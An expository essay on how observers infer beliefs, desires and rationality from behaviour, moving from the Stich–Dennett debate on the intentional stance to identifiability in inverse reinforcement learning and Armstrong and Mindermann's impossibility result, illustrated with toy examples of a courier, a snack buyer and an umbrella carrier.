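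### Does evolution make reasoners rational?

If Dennett's appeal to natural selection works, real reasoners should be close to ideal ones, because selection will have favoured true beliefs and good reasoning. Stich answers with experiments in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. The rats behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them ill, which was false.

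Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats doesn't come from food with a distinctive taste either, though he knows of no study that has checked. If he is right, evolution has given rats a rule that usually leads to false beliefs. The rule could still help them survive, because a rat with plenty to eat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but may die from eating a poisonous one.

But the rats' behaviour has another explanation. Suppose that being poisoned is as bad for a rat as missing a hundred meals. The rat should then avoid any food with more than a 1% chance of being poisonous. A rat that correctly put the chance at 5% would refuse the food, and so would a rat that was wrongly certain the food was poisonous. So the experiments show that evolution can produce excessive caution about harmless food, but they don't show whether the rat overestimates the risk or judges it correctly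 and has a strong desire to stay alive.

Stich's other reply, which doesn't depend on this, is that a way of reasoning can be invalid and still usually give the right answer in the surroundings where it evolved. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, think that hunting and gathering requires some logic, but not enough for complex statistical reasoning. In one study they cite, people thought that an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and 7% at the larger.

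Dennett could avoid these objections by defining rational reasoning as whatever natural selection favours, which would make evolved creatures rational by definition. But the observer could then no longer use logic or decision theory to work out what they believe. She would have to study their bodies, surroundings and history, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The soft line

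The soft line allows for imperfect agents. An observer starts with the theory of a perfectly rational agent and constructs variations on it, each with particular limits on memory or reasoning. She then finds the variation that best predicts the person's behaviour. For the boy, she might try one agent that forgets to carry digits and another that loses count when a queue forms.

In Dennett's account, an ideally rational agent would make every valid inference. Real agents make fewer, though they must make some to count as having beliefs at all. He doubted that a theory of belief could specify how many errors to allow. That would be like adding a rule to chess that allows up to some number of illegal moves in a game. The comparison is fair if the aim is to define good reasoning, but someone who wants to predict how a beginner will play needs to know which illegal moves beginners tend to make.

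In later work Dennett was friendlier to the soft line. He agreed that people learn from experience how others go wrong, but insisted that this knowledge depends on a framework of ideal rationality. Stich doesn't think anyone has such a framework. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. No theory of rationality answers these questions, and Stich doubts that we even know what they mean.

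### What exactly does the boy believe?

Dennett (1981) replied to Stich in the same year, in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. He asks exactly what the boy believes when he hands over the wrong change, and denies that there has to be an answer. Suppose that lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives her a dime and a penny. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the price is 14 cents, or that he has picked up a dime and three pennies. Any of these beliefs would lead him to hand over the same coins. He may also have been watching the next customer and had no definite belief about the sum, the price or the coins.

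The customer can still use the intentional stance to predict what the boy will do next. He thought he had given her the right change, so he will probably be surprised if she points out the mistake, and then hand over two more cents. To explain the mistake, Dennett would have her turn to the design stance and consider how the boy does sums and what distracts him.

She could easily test some of these possibilities by asking him the price or giving him the same sum again. Dennett's claim that there is no fact of the matter is plausible only for possibilities that no such test could tell apart, whether or not she ran it. Stich also accepts that claims about belief are somewhat vague, because he thinks we use them only to say that someone is in a state similar to one we might be in ourselves. But for Stich, "he got the sum wrong" is a good explanation in terms of belief, even if no one can fill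 in the details.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett extended the claim to a person's whole set of beliefs and desires. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do, and each dismisses his own failed predictions as noise.

For example, suppose Brown and Jones bet on 1,000 of Ella's choices, each between two options. They make the same bet 900 times and win 850 of those. On the other 100 choices they bet differently, and each wins 50. Both are right 90% of the time, and both think she departed from her usual pattern 100 times, but they agree on only 50 of those occasions.

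If there is no pattern in the failures that would let either man improve his interpretation, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Both patterns are real, and an observer can choose whichever suits her purposes. He applies this even to a case where Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can call his error noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett admits that a detailed enough study of her last moments would favour Brown, but says such a study would mean leaving the intentional stance.

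Dennett thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong. In one of his examples, an interpreter insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, on the grounds that she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then needs a further story to explain why she thought that. But if two interpretations are equally compact and accurate, his test for real patterns gives no reason to prefer either one.

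In a footnote, Dennett recalls two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Better predictions couldn't settle the dispute, because the two people already make the same predictions.

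The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can fit a person, but he thought this was harmless. He compared the interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison misses cases like Ella's, where Brown and Jones disagree about what she will do.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that if no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, we shouldn't insist that one of them must be right. But he has no idea how common such cases are. Ella is an invented character, so her story shows only that two interpretations could fit equally well. With a real person, one might fit better as soon as she faced a new kind of choice.

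### Charity, humanity and minimal rationality

An observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together, so she needs to restrict which combinations she allows. Otherwise, she could say that the boy knows the right change is 13 cents, wants to give it, and hands over 11 for no reason.

Davidson's restriction was a principle of charity, which he adapted from W. V. Quine's work on translation. Under this principle, an interpreter should prefer readings on which people are mostly consistent and mostly right. Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. They recommend the middle one, calling people irrational only when there is an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they go wrong. They think the stronger versions would distort even a philosopher such as Hegel,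 who wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. He meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misreport him.

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. It favours the interpretation on which someone's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as ours are. Stich's account is similar, because it compares people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. It explains why we can easily make sense of a slip in subtraction but not of Otto's excuse. But the result depends on who is interpreting. Stich accepts that the account can't be used to interpret exotic minds or the insane, which makes it a poor guide to any agent that doesn't make mistakes the way we do.

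Christopher Cherniak's condition of minimal rationality is weaker than the principle of charity. It requires an agent to make some of the sound inferences available to it, but not all of them, because the agent's time and memory are limited.

Applied to the boy, these views give different results:

| View | What he believes | What he wants | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | That 11 cents is right, because of a false belief about the coins or the price; or that it is too little | To give the right change; or to keep two cents | Not in his reasoning |
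| Dennett's reply | Possibly nothing definite about the sum | To give the right change | In how he works, as seen from the design stance |
| Charity | Mostly truths, with a false belief that has an understandable source | To give the right change | In one belief, such as a misread price |
| Humanity | That 11 cents is the right change | To give the right change | In his subtraction |
| Minimal rationality | Anything that leaves him able to make some sound inferences | Either | Not specified |

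On most of these views, the boy counts as honest, although a boy who wanted to keep two cents would have handed over the same coins. The customer could watch more sales. If the boy gives too much change as often as too little, he is probably bad at arithmetic. If the mistakes always favour him, cheating looks more likely, but he may just be using yesterday's price of 14 cents. The principles give her no way to weigh these explanations, except that charity and humanity both make her slow to call him a cheat.

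Bennett thinks that even the first version of a theory of belief should allow for error. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets a piece of bark of the same size and shape. The same movement would have brought it food in similar surroundings, so an observer can explain the failure by comparing it with the successes. An observer could use the same method to class the boy's change as a mistake if he usually gets it right, but it would help little with someone who makes the same error every time.

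### Beliefs and desires without rationality

Some philosophers would drop the assumption of rationality. They agree that an observer needs restrictions but see no reason why rationality should be one of them. Frank Ramsey showed how to work out someone's degrees of belief from her preferences if those preferences are consistent enough, and the degrees of belief he derived obey the laws of probability. But Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break those laws. So being able to describe someone as rational doesn't show that she is. An observer who drops the assumption has to find out how rational people are.

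Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that an observer can attribute beliefs and desires without attributing rationality. Suppose the battery light on a robotic vacuum cleaner comes on, and its owner thinks it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. She can predict where it will go by assuming that it will do the most rational thing, or by using a simple rule such as "if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room". The rule works whether or not she considers the robot rational. She could also attribute a faulty rule of inference to the robot and use that rule to predict its mistakes.

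For the boy, such a rule might be "if he believes he has a quarter in his hand and wants to give change, he gives back a dime and a penny". This would predict his next mistake better than assuming he is good at sums. Dennett's stance also offers less here than it seems to, because he declined to define rationality. Datteri points out that without a definition, two observers who both expect the most rational action may expect different actions.

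Datteri doesn't side with Stich or Dennett on how people actually interpret one another, and experiments with robots haven't settled the question. The most developed questionnaire, by Marchesi and colleagues, has 34 scenarios in which a humanoid robot called iCub performs simple tasks. For each scenario, people choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that doesn't. Datteri argues that such studies don't test whether people expect the robot to act rationally on its beliefs and desires. For example, a pedestrian may think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still not trust it to stop.

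One of Datteri's alternatives to the assumption of rationality is that a system always does the *least* rational thing, given its beliefs and desires. An observer who allows this can explain the vacuum cleaner's trip to the kitchen in two opposite ways. It may want to recharge and be acting rationally, or it may want to run its battery flat and be acting as irrationally as possible. If both descriptions predict every move it makes, watching it for longer won't reveal which is right.

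## How much can be recovered from an agent assumed to choose well?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the observer knows how well the agent chooses, which rules out agents that act as irrationally as possible. Often she is also assumed to know what the agent's actions lead to. She then looks for a reward function that explains the agent's policy, but even with these assumptions, many reward functions will fit.

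A courier at the end of his shift can ride straight home, or ride to the depot and deliver one last parcel. He always goes to the depot. This makes sense if riding home is worth 3 to him, riding to the depot is worth 0 and delivering the parcel is worth 5. He doesn't mind waiting, so his discount factor is 1 and the depot route is worth 5 in total.

### When a reward function fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, the action the agent takes must be worth at least as much as every other action, counting everything that follows from it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

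(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor. The matrices P_π and P_a give the chance of moving from any state to any other under the agent's policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy from then on. The condition compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with its expected value if the agent took action a once and then returned to the policy.

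The courier has only one choice to make, so for him the condition is simply

reward for riding to the depot + reward for delivering ≥ reward for riding home.

The numbers above satisfy the condition, since 0 + 5 is more than 3. It would also hold if delivering the parcel were worth 100, or if all three rewards were zero. Zero rewards fit any policy, because every action is equally good for an agent that cares about nothing. Amin and Singh point out that no further experiment can rule out zero rewards. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward function only for agents that care about something.

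Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Brown University (2024) teaches this method with a cap on each reward, because otherwise the observer could widen the margin without limit. If rewards must lie between 0 and 5, the method assigns 5 to each part of the courier's depot route and 0 to riding home. It would assign the same rewards if he only slightly preferred the depot, so the observer can't tell from them how much he prefers it.

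An observer who only wants to copy the agent can avoid the problem. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of main road and number of left turns. If a learner's routes match an expert driver's on the average value of each feature, they get the same total reward on average, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without finding out what the expert wants.

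### Noisy rationality

To allow for agents like Ana, who sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other, many IRL methods assume noisy rationality, which means choosing better options more often but not always. The formula is the one that MacDermott and colleagues used for a single choice, extended to count later consequences:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including what follows. As before, β measures how reliable the agent is. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best action.

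With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in value). Ana's odds of buying a doughnut are four to one, so if β is 1, a doughnut is worth log 4, or 1.39, more to her than fruit. If she bought doughnuts 60% of the time, the difference would be 0.41, and at 99% it would be 4.60. We can infer the strength of a preference from how often the agent makes the "wrong" choice, so we could not infer it if the agent never erred.

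For this calculation, the observer has to assume that β is positive, which rules out the possibility that Ana prefers fruit and usually gives in to temptation. The observer also has to know the size of β, because a β of 2 and a difference of 0.69 would produce the same purchases.

Economists use the same formula in dynamic discrete choice, but they attribute the variation in choices to passing wishes that the observer can't see, not to mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that if these wishes follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those that noisy rationality predicts. They also mention that Matějka and McKay derive the formula from a model in which people must spend effort to find out which option is better.

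Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the evidence to assign probabilities to reward functions instead of choosing one. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Ana is indifferent and that she values doughnuts more by 1.39, with β equal to 1. Any particular sequence of purchases with eight doughnuts in ten mornings has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ if she is indifferent and 0.8⁸ × 0.2² if she prefers doughnuts. The odds are now about seven to one that she prefers doughnuts. More purchases would sharpen this estimate. But if two reward functions predict the same policy, no number of purchases will change the relative odds the observer first gave them.

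### Predicting taxi routes

An observer also has to decide where the noise enters. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to whole routes. Like Abbeel and Ng, they want their model's routes to have the same average features as the driver's. Many mixtures of routes would do this, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. When each turn leads to a known place, this gives

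P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route).

A driver might choose noisily among whole routes or at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. If he chooses among whole routes, he takes each a third of the time. If he chooses at each junction, he takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If we observed the second pattern, we would infer from the junction model that he likes all three routes equally, but from the route model that he values the separate route log 2, or about 0.69, more than each of the others.

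Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described routes by 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. They fitted the features' weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct |
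|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Noise at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust describe this result as predicting nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the average share of distance. The improvement over assuming that drivers take the fastest route is modest. It is evidence about which routes drivers take, and other reward functions could predict the same routes.

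### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Some of these alternatives differ only in their units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change it either, if the agent will take the same number of steps whatever it does. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ziebart and colleagues chose a scale by expressing the drivers' negative rewards in seconds, with motorway driving set at 65 miles per hour. If the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows β, she doesn't need to choose a scale, because doubling the rewards would make the agent's choices more reliable.

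Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found another change that makes no difference to the best policy. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adjust the reward for each move:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

This is called potential-based shaping. For the courier, let the depot have a potential of 4 and everywhere else a potential of 0:

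| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 3 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |
| To the depot | 0 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |
| From the depot to the customer | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |
| Depot route in total | 5 | 5 |

The 4 he gains by arriving at the depot is subtracted when he leaves, so the route is still worth 5 and he still prefers it to going home. But the two reward functions imply different motives. With the original rewards, he wants to deliver the parcel and goes to the depot only to collect it. With the shaped rewards, he goes to the depot mostly to see his friends and hardly cares about the parcel. His behaviour doesn't show whether he wants the delivery or the visit for its own sake.

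Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that scaling and shaping are the only changes to the rewards that preserve the best policy in every environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much freedom this leaves when the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows β. In their model, the agent takes its own future noise into account when it plans. They proved that the observer can assign any value v(s) she likes to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

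R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(next state)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten free numbers, one for each state. If the observer sets all ten values to zero and β is 1, the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to a description of the policy.

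Economists often fill the gap by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Similarly, if we knew that the courier got nothing from riding to the depot, we could rule out the shaped rewards in the table. But a wrong assumption of this kind is hard to notice, because the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

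### What the observer can still predict

Shaping matters less for some predictions than for others. Suppose the courier's firm starts charging him 3 for each late delivery. With the original rewards, the depot route is now worth 0 + 2, which is less than the 3 he gets from going home, so we predict that he goes home. With the shaped rewards, the route is worth 4 − 2, and the prediction is the same. Any other potential would also give this prediction, because the fee lowers the route's value by the same amount whichever rewards we start with.

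The scale does matter here. If we doubled all the original rewards, they would explain his past behaviour equally well, but after the fee the depot route would be worth 7 and going home 6, so he would keep making deliveries. Amin and Singh compare choosing a scale to choosing between dollars and cents, which is harmless until we compare the rewards with a fee in actual dollars.

Now suppose a flood closes the road, so anyone who sets off for the depot has to turn back and go home with nothing. With the original rewards, the courier should go straight home. But if we had recorded that setting off for the depot was worth 4 to him, we would predict that he sets off anyway. Rawat and Rust explain that, in general, reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when the consequences of the actions change. They also cite proofs by Kalouptsidi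 and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. This is true of predictions about the fee, if the courier is noisily rational and we know β, but not of predictions about the flood.

Fu and colleagues (2018) encountered the problem with a simulated four-legged ant. According to Rawat and Rust, Fu's group trained the ant to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when trained by a method that mixes up the reward with the consequences of actions in the original environment, but it learned a new way to crawl when trained by a method that tries to separate the reward from a potential. The group's proof that this separation works covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, in environments without randomness.

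### Learning from changed environments

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from scaling, constant shifts and zero rewards "representational", because it concerns how we write the rewards down. They call the rest "experimental", because it remains only when the observer hasn't seen the agent in enough different environments. They prove that an observer who can choose what each action leads to can remove the experimental ambiguity with a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments.

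We can see why so few might be enough by offering Ana some gambles. Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 to her, nothing is worth 0, and fruit is somewhere in between. We offer her either fruit or a ticket with a 50% chance of winning a doughnut. If she takes the fruit, it is worth more than 0.5 to her, so we raise the chance to 75%. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01. This only works if Ana believes the odds we give her and never chooses by mistake.

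Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisily rational agent in two environments is enough to identify its reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Observing behaviour under two sufficiently different discount rates can also be enough. Suppose the courier has an impatient colleague with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. With the original rewards, the depot route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she should go home. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so she should go to the depot. We can tell which rewards are right by watching her, but only if we already know her discount factor and that she has the same rewards as the courier.

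We don't need a colleague if we can watch the courier himself during the flood. If he goes straight home, setting off for the depot isn't worth 4 to him. An observer who favours the shaped rewards could reply that he enjoys *arriving* at the depot, which the flood prevents. We could then try a day when the road is open but there are no parcels. If he goes home again, she could say that leaving the depot empty-handed would disappoint him by 4, which would cancel the pleasure of arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell's result guarantees that she will always have a reply like this, as long as his discount factor stays the same. Such replies sound contrived, but people do look forward to things and feel let down.

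Cao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that a reward depends on the state and the action but not on what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let it depend on what happens next, and find important structure that can't be seen under the simpler assumption. How much an observer can learn from an experiment therefore depends on what the observer thinks an agent could care about.

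A deadline can also help an observer identify an agent's rewards. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its choices depend more on immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting changes in the agent's policy are sometimes enough to identify the rewards, if the rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows the final payoff.

Demonstrations often take a lot of work to collect, for instance when a skilled person has to guide a robot through each one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm that chooses the most informative environments for demonstrations. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then requests more wherever they would add most to what it has already learned about the reward. In their experiments,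 it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that worked equally well across the environments. Their main results assume that the expert chooses optimally, apart from a known amount of noise. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how badly the expert chooses.

### Beliefs and desires

So far the observer has known what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. If she doesn't, she faces another ambiguity, even when the agent is perfectly rational.

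Nora takes an umbrella to work on a cloudy morning, though carrying it is a nuisance that costs her 1. Perhaps she thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and would hate to get wet, a loss of 20. Or perhaps she thinks there is a 50% chance and would mind only a little, a loss of 4. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 2 in both cases:

0.1 × 20 = 0.5 × 4 = 2

Since 2 is more than 1, she should take the umbrella either way. Any other probability and loss that multiply to 2 would explain her choice equally well. Assuming that she is noisily rational doesn't help, because the formula depends only on the expected loss. But a friend who sees her caught in the rain would want to know whether her loss is 20 or 4.

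The ambiguity is larger in bigger problems. With ten states and four actions, the policy supplies only 30 numbers, but the observer needs 40 to describe the rewards and another 360 to describe what the agent believes each action will lead to. She may not know the discount factor either. Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover all three from a policy without further assumptions.

Assuming rational expectations removes this ambiguity. If it rains on 10% of mornings like this one, an economist would assume that Nora knows this and infer that getting wet would cost her 20. If she actually believes the chance is 50%, his estimate is five times too high, and he can't detect the mistake from what she does on these mornings.

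He could test his estimate by showing her a reliable forecast with a 20% chance of rain. If getting wet is a loss of 20 to her, her expected loss without the umbrella is 4, and she should take it. If getting wet is a loss of 4, her expected loss is 0.8, and she should leave it at home. The test only works if Nora believes the forecast, just as Ana has to believe what her friend tells her about the fruit.

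## Why can any preference fit the behaviour of an agent of unknown rationality?

The forecast test tells us how much Nora minds getting wet only if she acts sensibly on the forecast. If she might be choosing badly in some way we don't know about, we can't tell how much she minds from whether she takes her umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their paper on Occam's razor, that any policy is compatible with any reward function when the agent's rationality is unknown.

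### Planners and rewards

They split an agent into two parts. The reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π. It contains everything about how the agent pursues what it wants, including its beliefs, its foresight and its mistakes. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

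Each of the three accounts of Ana is such a pair. If she likes doughnuts better, R is higher for doughnuts, and p usually picks the snack with the higher R. If she is fighting temptation, R is higher for fruit, and p picks the snack with the higher R except when she smells frying. If she is wrong about the fruit, R is higher for fresh fruit, but p chooses as if the fruit on the stall were stale.

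Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, which is the best behavioural data she could have. The observer knows what Ana would buy even if Ana had a blocked nose or had just chatted with the fruit seller. She can already predict everything Ana will do, so she would learn nothing from watching Ana any longer.

Their proofs use policies that pick a single action in each state. Ana's purchases look random, but suppose they follow a ten-morning cycle, with fruit on the fourth and ninth mornings and doughnuts on the rest. If the state includes the day of the cycle, her policy picks a single snack in each state.

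### Any reward function will do

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

So Ana may loathe doughnuts and have a planner that buys them on eight mornings out of ten, whatever her reward function. Requiring planners to respond to rewards would exclude this planner, but it wouldn't rule out that she loathes doughnuts. Another planner, equally compatible with her behaviour, could act perfectly rationally on every reward function except the one that penalises doughnuts, and output Ana's actual purchases for that one.

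The policy does rule out some planners. One that always buys fruit, whatever the reward function, could not produce Ana's purchases. The policy also rules out some combinations, such as a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that always favours the fruit on the stall. The observer can therefore learn that Ana either sometimes prefers doughnuts or sometimes chooses badly. To find out which, the observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward function.

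### The degenerate pairs

A degenerate pair puts the whole policy into either the planner or the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs. In Ana's case, "today's snack" means whichever snack she buys that morning in her cycle.

| Pair | What Ana wants | How she chooses | Her regret over ten mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every reward is 0 | Buys today's snack, whatever she wants | 0 |
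| Greedy | 1 for today's snack, 0 for the other | Takes the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| Negated greedy | −1 for today's snack, 0 for the other | Takes the lowest immediate reward | 10 |

If the indifferent pair is right, nothing a friend does can help or harm Ana. If the greedy pair is right, she wants a doughnut on the third morning and fruit on the fourth, and she never makes a mistake. The greedy planner considers only the next reward, but a perfectly rational planner would make the same purchases, because following the policy earns the highest reward available at every step. McGregor and colleagues used a similar construction to show that every system is optimal for something. If the negated pair is right, Ana makes the worst possible choice every morning, and her friend should always bring her the snack she would not have chosen.

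The negated pair comes from a step that works on any pair. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) is compatible, (−p, −R) is too. Any behaviour that fits the reward R therefore also fits its opposite, −R, if the agent's planner is −p instead of p.

The mirror images of sensible accounts can be elaborate. In the temptation account, Ana prefers fruit and buys it unless she smells frying. In its mirror image, she prefers doughnuts but sets out each morning to buy the snack she likes less. The smell of frying usually spoils this plan, and she buys the doughnut she likes. This second account is implausible, but it predicts exactly the same purchases and takes hardly any longer to describe.

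### The sign of β

The same thing happens if Ana's choices really are random. We saw that, with noisy rationality, her purchases tell us only that

β × (value of a doughnut − value of fruit) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

where β is her reliability. A negative β reverses the preference altogether:

| β | Value of a doughnut minus value of fruit | What Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | Doughnuts |
| 1 | 1.39 | Doughnuts |
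| −1 | −1.39 | Fruit, though she tends to pick the worse option |

In practice, researchers settle the size and sign of β by assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits models to individual users' choices between pairs of options, requires the weights in a user's reward function to add up to 1. This fixes the scale, but the method also assumes that people tend to choose what they like, which fixes the sign.

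In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the noisy-rationality formula from axioms. In his derivation, β is positive because one axiom is that better actions get higher probability. He calls this axiom "a minimal rationality condition" and offers his axioms as rules for how an agent should choose rather than as findings about how people choose.

We could try to measure β separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this requires a "calibration" reward function, one that the observer already knows. Suppose we repeatedly offer Ana one dollar or two, and she takes the two dollars 88% of the time. If each dollar is worth 1 to her, β is about 2, and a doughnut is worth 69 cents more to her than fruit. But this assumes that she wants more money, and that she is as reliable at the snack stalls as she is with cash. If she wanted less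 money, with each dollar worth −1 to her, β would be about −2 and we would infer that she prefers fruit.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a method for inferring rewards must either assume how people's behaviour depends on their rewards or learn this from cases where the rewards are already known.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

This ambiguity might matter little to a helper if a wrong guess did little harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the possible harm by adapting a theorem about faulty rewards from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a household robot that registers the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited its sensor. But if any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether that reward is false or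 whether its reward for baking cakes is false and its owners want it to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Suppose a helper has to choose either a doughnut or fruit for Ana, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If he brings a doughnut, the worst case is that doughnuts are worth −1 and fruit is worth 1. His regret is then 2, the maximum possible. Fruit carries the same risk. If he flips a coin, he gets 0 on average in either worst case, when he could have got 1, so his expected regret is only 1.

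He can't guarantee himself a lower regret than the coin gives him. Suppose his average reward is v when doughnuts are worth 1 and fruit −1. If the values are swapped, his average reward is −v. His regret is 1 − v in the first case and 1 + v in the second. These add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. If he copies Ana's habit of buying doughnuts 80% of the time, v is 0.6, and he risks a regret of 1.6.

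Armstrong and Mindermann's general result is

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The coin flip reaches this minimum only because we let the helper choose at random, as Everitt and colleagues do. A helper who can't randomise, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, risks the full 2. If he chooses on many mornings, he can alternate. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which an agent doesn't know which of two states has the reward. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

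Because every reward function is compatible with Ana's policy, these bounds apply to a helper who has watched her for twenty years just as they would to one who had never met her.

But the worst case may be very unlikely. If the helper is 99% sure that doughnuts are worth 1 to Ana and fruit −1, and thinks the only alternative is the reverse, his expected regret from bringing a doughnut is only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. His confidence may well be reasonable, but he can't have got it from what she buys alone, because an account of Ana and its mirror image predict her purchases equally well.

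### Why more observation does not help

The experiments Amin and Singh proposed work because two reward functions that differ in more than how they are written will lead a rational agent to behave differently in at least one environment. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the ambiguity from an unknown planner remains however many environments we try.

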